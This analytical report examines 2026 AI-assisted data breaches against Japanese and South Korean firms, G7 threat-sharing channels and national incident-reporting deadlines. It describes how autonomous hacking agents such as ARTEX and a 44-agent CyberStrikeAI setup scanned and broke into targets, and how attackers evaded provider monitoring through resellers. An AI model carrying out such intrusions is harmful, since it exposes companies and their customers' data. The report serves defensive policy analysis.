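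GMO Cybersecurity went further in mid-October, after examining forensic logs, the records that investigators preserve after an intrusion. Drawing on research into telling human attackers from AI by their logs, Fukumori Daiki, the head of its cybercrime centre, concluded that the use of AI was almost certain, according to ITmedia NEWS' *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI* (2026). His company had found attackers using AI to look for flaws in software versions that public vulnerability notices did not mention. Like Cyber Security Cloud, it had also seen attackers switch between hundreds of addresses.

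ITmedia NEWS gives no number of victims for this analysis and no error rate for the method, so it is hard to know how far to trust "almost certain". A week earlier, another expert had told ITmedia NEWS that an outsider could not prove AI had been used in any single incident, though it would be unnatural to assume that attackers weren't using it. Stronger evidence had to come from the attackers' own computers.

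### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

Investigators first got such evidence from attacks on South Korea. On 7 October, the American security firm CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), about a campaign that ran from late September to early October. Coker (2026) explains in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that CrowdStrike's researchers traced all the attacks to one internet address. The server there was running an AI tool called ARTEX. Files on that server led them to a second one in Hong Kong. On both servers, the attacker had left publicly accessible folders containing instructions in Chinese for an AI model, settings for ARTEX and records of the attacker's conversations with AI.

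ARTEX is an autonomous tool for penetration testing, in which a specialist, with the owner's permission, tries to break into a system to find its weak points. A Chinese-speaking developer had published it for free, with its source code. According to *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026), the user enters a target, a goal and the limits of what is allowed. The user also connects an AI model, because the tool doesn't include one.

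The South Korean security company AhnLab found that ARTEX divides its work among three agents. One sets the goals, the second plans each task, and the third carries it out with ordinary security software. The second agent then uses the result to plan the next task. This is the main difference between ARTEX and a scanner, which does not change its plan when a site responds unexpectedly. In an isolated test network, AhnLab gave ARTEX a few plain sentences of instruction, and it took control of a web server without further help.

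A person still has to choose the victims, pay for a model, rent servers, decide which stolen data is valuable and find a buyer. The limits the user enters don't stop a criminal, who can name a bank that never gave permission. In the South Korean case, the attacker asked an AI model where to sell Korean data. The attacker also asked for a security researcher's CV that described the results of the hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

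*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that police opened an investigation covering seven financial firms on 6 October, while Reuters counted at least nine targeted banks. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, and KB Kookmin Bank said 119. Yegaram Savings Bank reported another 40,000, according to Coker. CrowdStrike could not confirm the total number of victims.

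CrowdStrike was less sure who the attacker was. It had "moderate confidence" that the person spoke Chinese and wanted money. The CV request pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but a date of birth elsewhere in the records did not match that age. CrowdStrike also wrote that the attacker had used AI alongside traditional hacking methods. The published accounts don't separate what ARTEX did from what the person did by hand. President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet on 6 October that some of the cases showed signs of possible AI use.

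### The servers aimed at Japan

GMO Cybersecurity published the equivalent finding for Japan on 19 October, the day before the G7 ministers met. *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) reports that the company examined a server behind intrusions at Japanese companies and found that the attackers had used ARTEX. Almost all the server's targets were in Japan. They included about 20 companies, nine of them in the same industry.

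The company then looked for similar machines and found six more that used AI and attacked mostly Japanese companies. Each concentrated on certain industries, such as insurance and finance for one and education, gifts and printing for another. Across the investigation, eight of the targeted companies had announced leaks in September or October. GMO gave its findings to law enforcement.

This is direct evidence that attackers used AI against Japanese companies, but it has limits. GMO confirmed ARTEX on the first server and described the other six only as using AI. A company's place on a target list doesn't prove that the attack succeeded, or that a leak the company announced came from that attack. GMO concluded that a single group was responsible for several of the leaks. That fits the way industries were divided among the servers, but several customers of one criminal service could produce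 the same pattern. GMO said its account covered only what it could observe, and it was still checking whether the attackers had targets outside Japan and South Korea.

Four days later, Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) showed that ARTEX was not the only AI tool in use. It examines three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japan, with their tools, target lists, results and command records. In the first, AI ran the whole attack. In the second, people were in charge and used AI to help them plan and build tools. In the third, the only traces of AI were in how the tools were made.

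The first set used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool. According to TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), the operator had divided the work, from studying the target to stealing data and writing reports, among 44 linked agents. The system could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. All 44 agents could be the same model with different instructions, so their number is less informative than it sounds.

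During a short period in October, this system probed at least 19 organisations for vulnerabilities, at least 16 of them in Japan. TECH+ does not report how many times the attackers found a way in. The three cases also show how loose the term "AI attack" is. A strict definition would cover only the first case, while a broad one would cover all three, as well as crimes in which AI played a minor part, such as translating a ransom note.

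The closest thing to official confirmation in Japan came on 26 October, in a National Cybersecurity Office paper on data leaks. According to ScanNetSecurity, the office said the attackers were probably using AI both to study their targets and to break in, and warned that similar attacks might continue. The office collects case details from ministries, so it may know of incidents that no company has described publicly.

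ScanNetSecurity's summary of the paper mentions no tool, AI model or number of AI-related cases. The office may also have relied partly on the evidence GMO had given law enforcement the week before. The office's judgement therefore adds some confidence, but less than a fully independent investigation would.

### How much of the wave the evidence covers

The strongest evidence covers the fewest companies.

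| Finding | What the investigators examined | Organisations covered | Use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macnica, 7 October | Public announcements and some logs | 81 cases since July | Inferred |
| CrowdStrike, 7 October | The attacker's servers and AI conversations | South Korean financial firms, total unconfirmed | Observed |
| Cyber Security Cloud, 9 October | Recorded web traffic | Not given | Inferred |
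| GMO, mid-October | Forensic logs | Not given | Inferred |
| GMO, 19 October | The attackers' servers | About 20 targets of the first server; 8 targets in all had announced leaks | Observed |
| Trend Micro, 23 October | Three sets of attackers' servers | At least 19 probed in the first case, 16 or more in Japan | Observed |
| National Cybersecurity Office, 26 October | Not given | Not given | Judged likely |

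According to the title of GMO's report, AI was the source of "many" of the intrusions. The published evidence is far from proving that. Yoshikawa Takashi, a malware analyst at Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, counted more than 60 announced cases in September and nearly as many in the first half of October, in Toyo Keizai Online's *サイバー攻撃者がAI利用で｢手間｣を減らす* (2026). Eight companies out of roughly 120 cases is about 7%.

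The real share is probably higher. GMO could count only the servers it found, and attackers who keep their folders closed leave much less to discover. The traffic patterns also suggest that AI was used in cases where nobody has found the server. But the range between 7% and "most" is wide, and public announcements are unlikely to narrow it, since Macnica could not classify 65 cases.

### Was it frontier AI?

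Nobody has publicly identified the AI models the intruders used in the Japanese attacks. ITmedia NEWS notes that GMO's report does not name any, and TECH+ identifies the tool in Trend Micro's first case but not the model behind it. Of these cases, only the South Korean campaign has a published list of models.

The attacker there ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. The attacker also used two other models for other work: Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, and GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking ability. "Flash" is a common label for a lighter, cheaper version of a model, so the main model in this campaign was almost certainly not frontier AI.

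Several headlines also named Anthropic's Claude, but the evidence for its involvement is less clear. CrowdStrike found records from Claude Code, Anthropic's program for AI-assisted programming. Users can connect Claude Code to another company's model, and this attacker used it with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), a second-hand account, notes that the reporting does not establish which model ran the other sessions, so the attacker may or may not have used Claude itself.

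The G7 chair's statement discusses what providers of frontier models could do, but those measures would have had little effect on a criminal using a cheap model. CrowdStrike also thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. In that case, a developer watching for suspicious accounts would see the reseller's account and might never learn who was behind the requests.

ARTEX's author announced on 8 October that the tool was for academic research and had no connection with the attacks, and stopped publishing it. But a week later, AhnLab reported that other people were distributing modified copies. It had found 600 public internet addresses running ARTEX, mostly in the United States, China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but could not assume that all of them belonged to attackers, because security staff also use the tool.

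State-linked groups have also adopted ARTEX. Microsoft reported on 21 October that attackers linked to the Chinese government were automating their work with it, according to 村田. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a separate spying operation that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Because users choose which model ARTEX runs on, any copy can improve when a better model becomes available, without changes to the tool itself.

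### The case against blaming AI

Many Japanese specialists think the attention to AI is misplaced. ＠IT interviewed several of them between 6 and 9 October, before GMO reported its discovery. Ueno Sen argued that saying "Japan's damage is AI's fault" distracts people from the real cause. Another interviewee, speaking anonymously, said companies can take basic precautions without spending money.

The evidence about how the attackers got in supports them. Trend Micro found that they used the same entry points as ever, outdated systems open to the internet and careless settings. Yoshikawa describes most of the weaknesses as types specialists had known about for years. Kawaguchi Hiroshi thought attackers had probably used AI for large-scale searches, though he admitted he had no proof. But he blamed the damage on problems that companies had left unfixed. Nawa Toshio pointed to data left in disused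 systems or with former contractors, where a company may not think to look.

*GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ、国に「能動的サイバー防御」要請* (岡田, 2026) reports that attackers broke into GMO's own group through a weakness that its in-house hackers had warned about but the group had not fixed in time. The group explained that it had proceeded carefully because a fix might affect its services and it had other priorities to weigh. Companies often delay repairs for such reasons, since a repair can take an online shop down for a night, while the attack it would prevent may never come.

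Nishio Motoki offered a different explanation, in which AI would have played a smaller role. He told ＠IT that login details for almost all the victims were on sale shortly before the attacks. This fits the Information-technology Promotion Agency's finding about stolen and misused accounts.

Nishio's observation would be stronger with a comparison group. Criminals trade huge numbers of passwords, and large companies have thousands of employees. If most companies that escaped attack also had login details on sale, the sales would do little to explain why the victims were attacked. Among the 16 cases that Macnica could classify, only four involved accounts or logins. The attacker in Cyber Security Cloud's records also did not need a stolen password at first, and logged in as an ordinary customer.

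On 6 October, Nawa found insufficient grounds for blaming AI or a single attacker, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. The servers that GMO and Trend Micro later described answer part of his objection, because they show that AI was used against Japanese targets. His warning that a rise in announcements is not the same as a rise in attacks still applies.

### Do the two views conflict?

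The two explanations are compatible on most points. Old weaknesses explain why the attacks could succeed, and AI helps to explain why attackers reached so many of those weaknesses so quickly. Kawaguchi observed that the flaws had existed for months or years, which strengthens the second explanation. Long-standing flaws can't by themselves account for a sudden rise in attacks, so something must have changed on the attackers' side.

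The two causes work together because the number of break-ins is the number of sites that attackers examine multiplied by the share of those sites with a flaw they can use.

| Situation | Sites examined | Share with a usable flaw | Break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People search by hand | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| AI agents search | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| AI agents search after companies fix most flaws | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
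| People search by hand after the same repairs | 100 | 1% | 1 |

AI causes the whole increase from 5 break-ins to 50, since the flaws stay the same. Yet the repairs prevent 40 of those 50 even if nothing is done about AI. The 50 break-ins can't be divided into a percentage that is AI's fault and a percentage that is the companies', because each break-in needed both a search and a flaw. Ueno is right that most victims can do far more about the flaws than about AI. That is a good reason to put repairs first, but it does not show that AI was unimportant.

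Morii Masakatsu, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, thinks AI is a threat but hard to call a major one if organisations deal properly with known vulnerabilities, according to INTERNET Watch's *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026). GMO's log analysis suggests that fixing known vulnerabilities may not be enough. If AI finds flaws in software versions that the public notices don't list, a company could follow every notice and still be open to attack. The notices also don't cover flaws in a site's own design.

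Both positions depend on what "known" means. A type of mistake, such as letting one customer see another's data, may have been known for decades even if nobody has noticed it on a particular website. A diligent company can look for such mistakes, but that takes skilled staff, and a small library or railway may have none. Sugiura Takayuki told ＠IT that AI agents were already better than a typical security engineer at breaking into systems. If he is right, many organisations would need their own AI tools to find their flaws before an attacker does.

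Fukumori's view falls between the two camps, although his company sells AI-based defences. He thought experienced attackers had carefully studied the gaps between how companies defend themselves and how intruders work, and then used AI to exploit those gaps. He did not think the attacks had multiplied only because AI lets anyone become a hacker. The South Korean case fits his account less well, since an attacker who leaves private conversations in an open folder and asks for a CV does not seem experienced. Both experienced and inexperienced attackers may be active, and inexperienced ones are likely to become more common as the tools get easier to use.

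The dispute about blame also affects who is held responsible for defence. After the attack on his group, GMO's chief executive, Kumagai Masatoshi, asked the government to use "active cyber defence", in which the state acts against attackers' systems before they can do more harm. According to 岡田, critics on social media accused him of shifting responsibility. His request has some merit, because a company has no legal power to shut down a server in Hong Kong that is attacking 20 of its competitors. But his group could have fixed the flaw its own staff had reported, and would have needed to whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

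## Through which channels would G7 countries share what they know?

A footnote in the chair's statement lists four existing G7 channels: one each for digital policy, national cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. Judging by their published papers, all four mainly prepare policy, and only the financial authorities regularly rehearse for a crisis. Urgent technical warnings mostly travel outside these channels, between national agencies and security companies.

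### Digital ministries, cyber agencies and diplomats

The Digital and Technology Working Group is the channel closest to the ministers who met on 20 October. The footnote, as 春夏冬 reproduces it, does not describe the group's members, but they are presumably officials from the digital ministries, who prepare the ministers' meetings and texts. The group covers more of AI than the other three channels, because it deals with how models behave as well as with hackers. Its main task on AI risk is to hold the talks the ministers promised in May about comparing assessment frameworks. Those talks could help a government understand a company's safety report, but they would not help a bank during an attack.

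The Cybersecurity Working Group brings together the agencies that defend national networks, along with the European Commission. G7 members set it up in 2024 on Italy's initiative, and it first met in Rome that May, according to *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group* by ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI took over the chair in January 2026. The members share threat analyses and good practices and help write common guidelines.

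In a declaration on 27 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) warned that attackers were already using language models in attacks and that AI systems had become valuable targets themselves. It expected attackers to automate more of their work. Its mostly conventional advice was to apply basic security everywhere and repair the most critical vulnerabilities first. Many Japanese specialists gave similar advice in October. The group planned a second meeting for the autumn, before the United States takes over the chair in 2027.

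Its most practical work on AI is a paper that Germany and Italy negotiated and the group published in mid-May. The paper sets out the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" (SBOM) for AI, which is a list of a product's components. If researchers find malicious code in a widely used AI component, a hospital with complete lists can quickly check which of its systems contain it instead of asking every supplier. The lists make a shared warning more useful, but only if the flaw is in an AI product. They would not have helped a Japanese retailer whose ordinary website was under attack from somebody else's AI.

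Diplomats would use the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which G7 leaders decided to create at their 2016 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan. Japan's ambassador for cyber policy chaired its first meeting that October. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's *G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group (ISCG)*, the delegates discussed how to promote international law, norms, confidence-building measures and capacity building in cyberspace. AI was not on that list, and there is little public evidence of what the group has done about it since. The group would matter most once governments wanted to act against an attacker abroad, for instance by jointly blaming a state or by asking the authorities in Hong Kong about a server there.

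### Financial authorities and their exercises

The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, has done the most to prepare for a crisis. Its work includes coordinating the G7's response to a cyber incident in the finance sector, according to a British government page, *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025).

In September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) published a statement on three ways AI affects bank security. Defenders can use AI to spot unusual activity and decide which flaws to repair first. Attackers can use it to write convincing messages and search a network faster. They can also target the banks' own AI systems, for example by corrupting the data a model learns from. The group added that an incident at one widely used AI provider could affect many banks at once.

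The group issued its statement seven months before Mythos Preview completed the British test on a simulated company network, so it had identified the problem early. But the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". It lists questions for banks to consider, such as whether their emergency plans cover AI-specific incidents.

In their communiqué of 19 May 2026, the finance ministers noted that the G7 was doing further work to map AI-related cyber risks and, "where appropriate", to improve information sharing, in light of recent frontier models (G7, 2026). The words "where appropriate" let each authority decide what to hold back. Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, was firmer at a press conference that day, saying that ministers had "agreed to strengthen" the exchange of information because of models such as Mythos, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The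 Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

The day before, the group had finished an exercise simulating a large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions, in which finance ministries, central banks and supervisors practised responding together. It followed a similar exercise in 2024 and tested improvements the members had made since then. According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026), the members have also adopted a long-term plan for more frequent exercises. In the same release, Francis Brooke of the US Treasury said his department looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the group. This is a sign of continuity, since the United States will hold the presidency next.

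If an AI model finds thousands of flaws in a bank's systems, the bank can't repair them all at once. Katayama addressed this problem in July, saying the G7 would discuss criteria for which systems to fix first, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). Information sharing can make this problem worse, because without such criteria, vulnerabilities reported by an ally might only add to a country's existing backlog.

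The finance ministers and central bank governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October, five days before the digital ministers' meeting. Katayama said they decided there to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks (Reuters, cited in Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). These would be tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis without touching real systems. The French presidency's communiqué was more cautious, recording that participants had discussed the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk and ways to strengthen their collective preparedness. Radiocor's *G7*, an Italian news agency report, treats this as only partial confirmation of the exercises. EconoTimes reported that officials had announced no date for them by 17 October.

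The plan is credible because the Cyber Expert Group already runs such exercises and wants to hold more. A tabletop exercise can reveal that a telephone list is out of date, or that two authorities each expect the other to warn the public, but it cannot test whether a bank's computers would detect an attack. An exercise on AI would need a much tighter timetable than older ones, since an AI agent may attack hundreds of companies while officials are still arranging their first call.

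### How a warning travels

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into an insurer in Milan. The insurer's staff notice that somebody downloaded thousands of customer files overnight, but they can't tell from the traffic which AI model was used. The model's developer might notice an account whose requests look like steps in a break-in and still not know whether the attack worked.

The insurer's analysts then search its logs for "indicators of compromise", technical details that other companies can look for in their own records. These include the attacker's IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), digital fingerprints of harmful files, and distinctive text or sequences of requests. The analysts leave out customers' names, which other companies don't need for the search.

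Some markers go out of date quickly. The attacker in Cyber Security Cloud's records switched between hundreds of IP addresses, so a list of them would have done little to block the next attack a few days later, though it could still help a company discover a past intrusion. Traces of the attack tool usually last longer, because the attacker has to alter the software to remove them.

Before sending anything, the insurer limits who may see it. Many organisations use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

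| Label | Who may see the information | What the insurer might send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The name of an employee under suspicion |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, where staff need it | Details of a flaw that the insurer has not yet repaired |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need it | Markers that a security firm may use to protect its customers |
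| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of the attack for all insurers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | General advice after the repair |

The Cyber Expert Group's 2025 statement is labelled TLP:CLEAR on every page. The labels are a convention, and a recipient who ignores one is likely to receive less next time. Too strict a label can defeat the purpose of a warning. An official in Tokyo who receives the markers under TLP:RED can't give them to the companies that need to search their logs.

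In the simplest case, the insurer sends the markers to Italy's cybersecurity agency, which checks them and forwards them to its counterparts abroad. Those agencies then have to reach companies in their own countries. Japan began strengthening this last step in May, when the government promised to gather and analyse information for operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (Jiji Press, 2026). Katayama had announced a separate forum for finance six days earlier. *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026) reported that the forum has 36 members, including large and online banks and the Bank of Japan, and receives input from the US government.

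Finally, each company searches its own systems. A match justifies a closer look but does not prove a break-in, because innocent users may share an IP address with the attacker. A company that finds an intrusion may discover new markers and send them back along the same route. But a company cannot do this search if it has already deleted its logs, and a small firm may have nobody who knows how.

### Where sharing stalls

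Secrecy is often the hardest obstacle for governments. If an intelligence agency found an attacker's IP addresses by secretly watching a server, sharing them could reveal that it was watching. By custom, an agency also needs a foreign service's permission before passing on secrets that service gave it. A warning shared freely among the Five Eyes may therefore need fresh approval before it can be shared with France or Japan.

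Companies have other reasons to hesitate to share. A frank description of how an intruder got in could become evidence in a customer's lawsuit, so the company's lawyers will want to read it first. They will also want to check any IP addresses, which can count as personal data in the EU. An AI developer also has trade secrets to protect. If it explains in detail how it caught a criminal, competitors learn how its monitoring works, and so do other criminals if the explanation leaks. A full description of a jailbreak is riskier still, because a reader could use it to repeat the jailbreak.

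Identifying the attacker, known as attribution, should delay a warning less than it often does. A bank can block an IP address without knowing who is using it, so investigators can send the markers at once and settle who was responsible later. CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean attacks without being sure who was behind them. A government may find this harder, because even a purely technical warning that mentions Chinese text and a server in Hong Kong will lead journalists to ask about China before the diplomats have agreed on an answer.

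These problems are easier to solve between people who trust each other, and the June dispute over Anthropic's models made trust harder. A government that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has reason to wonder how quickly Washington would warn it of an attack. The United States may also have doubts, because if it tells six other governments about an unrepaired vulnerability, their spies could use it. Regular meetings and exercises probably help, even when they produce only cautious papers, because officials are more willing to send a half-confirmed warning to somebody they know.

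### ARTEX: South Korea first, Japan twelve days later

The attacks with ARTEX are a good test of what faster sharing could achieve, because investigators identified the tool in South Korea before anyone confirmed its use against Japan.

| Date in 2026 | South Korea | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late September to early October | An attacker breaches several financial firms | Many companies announce data leaks |
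| 6 October | Police open an investigation | |
| 7 October | CrowdStrike and the press report the use of ARTEX | The privacy regulator warns companies about intrusions |
| 9 October | | Six official bodies issue warnings |
| 19 October | | GMO Cybersecurity reports ARTEX on a server aimed at Japanese companies |

Secrecy can't explain all of the twelve days between CrowdStrike's report and GMO's. A promising marker was already public on the morning of 7 October. Some of the web servers in the South Korean attacks displayed the Chinese title of ARTEX's control panel, and *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) printed that title in full. Specialists can scan the internet for servers displaying a particular title. A Japanese team could have listed the matching servers that day and asked companies to look for them in their logs, and perhaps one did. The list would have included false alarms,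 since honest security testers also use ARTEX, and it would have missed any attacker who had changed or hidden the title.

A government channel could have saved time mainly before 7 October. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean investigators had found traces of ARTEX in attacks that began the previous week. If they had sent that name to Japan on 1 October, Japanese companies could have started searching six days sooner. That might have protected a company that was on a target list but had not yet lost data. It would have come too late for companies that had announced leaks in September.

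Defenders could also have used the extra days to study the tool. At first, anyone could download ARTEX, run it in a test network and record the traces it left. By 9 October, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub was gone, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). After that, defenders would have had to find someone else's copy and check that it matched the original.

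South Korea is not a G7 member, so its warning would not have gone through any of the four channels unless a member passed it on. The warning would more naturally have gone from South Korea's incident-response team to Japan's, since both belong to APCERT, a network of such teams in the Asia-Pacific region. A G7 agreement that covered only members would have excluded South Korea, which had the most relevant evidence.

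South Korea could also have benefited from the G7's help. 정 reports that the attacker used about 20 IP addresses in more than ten countries, including Japan, the United States and Germany. Companies in at least three G7 countries may therefore have held connection records that could help trace the attacker. Government cooperation has an advantage here because police, unlike private security firms, can demand such records.

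Private firms published the main technical findings in both countries, and their reports reached foreign readers without the G7's help. Language can still delay the spread of such reports. GMO published its report in Japanese on 19 October, and eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026), an English account for security specialists, followed on 22 October. A bank in Toronto can search for an IP address whatever language the report is in, but its staff first have to know that the report exists.

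### Would a high-level group help?

The high-level group that the chair's statement mentions as an option would be most useful in a crisis that no single channel could handle. Suppose thieves copy a leading AI model on a Friday and criminals start using it against banks on Saturday. Digital ministries would want to talk to the developer, and cyber agencies would send out markers. Finance ministries would worry about payments, and foreign ministries would approach the country where the thieves seemed to be. The developer could receive calls from up to 28 offices, four in each of seven countries.

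Cyber agencies and bank supervisors might also give conflicting advice. The agencies might tell banks to install an emergency patch at once, while the supervisors feared that a faulty patch would stop payments. Senior officials could settle the disagreement in one call if their governments had given them the authority. They could also order an agency to release a secret list of markers sooner than its staff would dare to.

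In ordinary cases, though, a high-level group could easily slow down sharing. Technicians can exchange markers within an hour, but it might take a day if senior officials had to approve the exchange. The G7 also has no secretariat to prepare the group's work, so that would fall to the presidency and probably to many of the people who already run the four channels.

Those channels are more connected than the statement might suggest. The G7 digital ministers wrote in their Paris declaration that the Cybersecurity Working Group's papers had informed their discussions on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a wider body than the G7, is also working on cyber risk in finance. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about how frontier AI affects that risk (FSB, 2026). He called for strong response and recovery plans at financial institutions.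 A G7 group that asked banks for the same plans would create extra work without making them safer.

Each government would also have to decide who speaks for it. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would need to set up an arrangement across its ministries in advance to join the group's discussions from the start. Without one, its representative might have to call several ministries before agreeing to anything. The other members would need similar arrangements, which no international group can make for them.

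On balance, the group seems worth having if it stays out of routine sharing and meets only in emergencies. It would need a short list of officials whom the others can reach at night, permission from each government to release information, and a clear rule for when to meet. The finance ministers' planned exercises would be a cheap way to test it. The organisers could invite people from the other three channels, run one scenario with a high-level group and a similar one without it, and compare how long a usable warning takes to reach a bank.

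## How quickly must attacks and AI incidents be reported today?

A company in a G7 country that discovers a serious cyberattack usually has one to five days to send the authorities a first report. The laws now in force give AI developers one to fifteen days, but they cover only a few kinds of incident. If an attacker uses a developer's model to break into another company, the developer may not have to report the attack at all.

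Nearly all these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If nobody notices a break-in for months, it can go unreported that long without anyone breaking a reporting law.

### Japan: "promptly", then in full

Japan's newest reporting duty took effect on 1 October 2026, nineteen days before the G7 ministers met. It comes from the active cyber defence laws of May 2025, which also let the police and the armed forces disable attackers' servers.

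The duty applies to relatively few organisations. *サイバー対処能力強化法* (渡邉, 2026), a guide for company lawyers, explains that the government first designates an operator by name, and the operator then identifies which of its systems are covered. By 1 July the government had designated 258 operators in 15 fields, including electricity, railways, telecommunications and finance. Daiwa Securities is among them, while the barbecue chain Yakiniku King is in a field the law does not cover.

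A designated operator must report attacks on the computers its essential service depends on, including some of the login systems and network equipment connected to them. For the most important equipment, even a failed attack may have to be reported. This could give the government early notice of an AI agent that attacks a hundred operators but gets into only two.

A reporting order issued by Japan's Cabinet Office and seven ministries requires the operator to report "promptly" after learning of the incident, and again in full within 30 days. Under draft guidance from July, "promptly" means three to five days for most attacks and less for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. The reports go to the minister for the operator's industry and to the Prime Minister, whose National Cybersecurity Office handles them.

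Under the draft guidance, the clock starts when the operator can reasonably conclude that a reportable incident has happened. An automatic alarm does not normally start it. 渡邉 gives the example of a cloud provider that notices strange traffic on Monday but tells its customer only on Thursday. The customer has the legal duty to report, so it needs a contract that requires the provider to notify it sooner.

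The penalties are small. An operator that misses the deadline can be fined up to 2 million yen, but only if it then disobeys an order to put things right.

Japan's personal-data law applies to far more companies, including shops and restaurants. A business that suffers a leak through unauthorized access must tell the privacy commission, however few people are affected. The first report is due within about three to five days and the full one within 60. The commission bases its monthly figures on these reports.

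### Europe's early warning

The EU's NIS2 directive on network and information security sets the shortest general deadline of the laws compared here. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, from energy and transport to food production. After a significant incident, an organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification with a first assessment, and then another month to send a final report.

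The early warning can be very short. It has to indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. An airline can answer both questions long before it knows how the intruder got in.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and France missed the October 2024 deadline for passing its own. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly. It gives any organisation 72 hours to tell a data protection authority about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

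Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a third duty, which requires makers of software and connected devices to report within 24 hours any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They report through a single platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps to run, as 三宅法律事務所's *デジタル ガバナンス サイバーセキュリティニュースNo9 EU CRA* (2026) explains. A company that was broken into through a flaw in its own website, like some of the victims in Japan, would not normally have to report it under this law.

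### The United States, Britain and Canada

The United States Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but most companies do not yet have to obey it. The law will give infrastructure operators 72 hours to report an attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 72 hours begin when the operator reasonably believes that a reportable attack has happened.

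CISA first has to finalize a rule that defines exactly who must report and what. It missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) notes that the two deadlines are set in the statute, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about scope.

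American companies do have other reporting duties. Listed companies must tell investors about an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. Starks reported in October 2026, in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, that a separate rule will soon give federal contractors that hold sensitive government data 72 hours to report a breach. California gives businesses 30 days to tell residents whose data they have lost.

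In Britain, the 2018 network security regulations give operators of essential services 72 hours to notify their regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, provides for a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72. It also covers data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Under the bill, the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, gets a copy of each report. This matters for a G7 scheme because the NCSC regularly talks to its counterparts abroad, while a water regulator has few foreign contacts.

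Canada's Bill C-8, from June 2025, leaves the deadline to regulations but caps it at 72 hours. Reports would go to the Communications Security Establishment, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. Canadian privacy law requires notice of a dangerous data breach "as soon as feasible".

| Duty on victims | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing with foreign governments |
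| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, active cyber defence law | Designated infrastructure operators | Attack on an important system, including some failed attempts | "Promptly" (3–5 days in draft guidance); full report in 30 days | Industry minister and Prime Minister | The reporting order does not mention it |
| Japan, personal-data law | Any business with personal data | Leak or likely leak through unauthorized access | About 3–5 days; full report in 60 days | Privacy commission or industry ministry | The commission may inform foreign privacy regulators |
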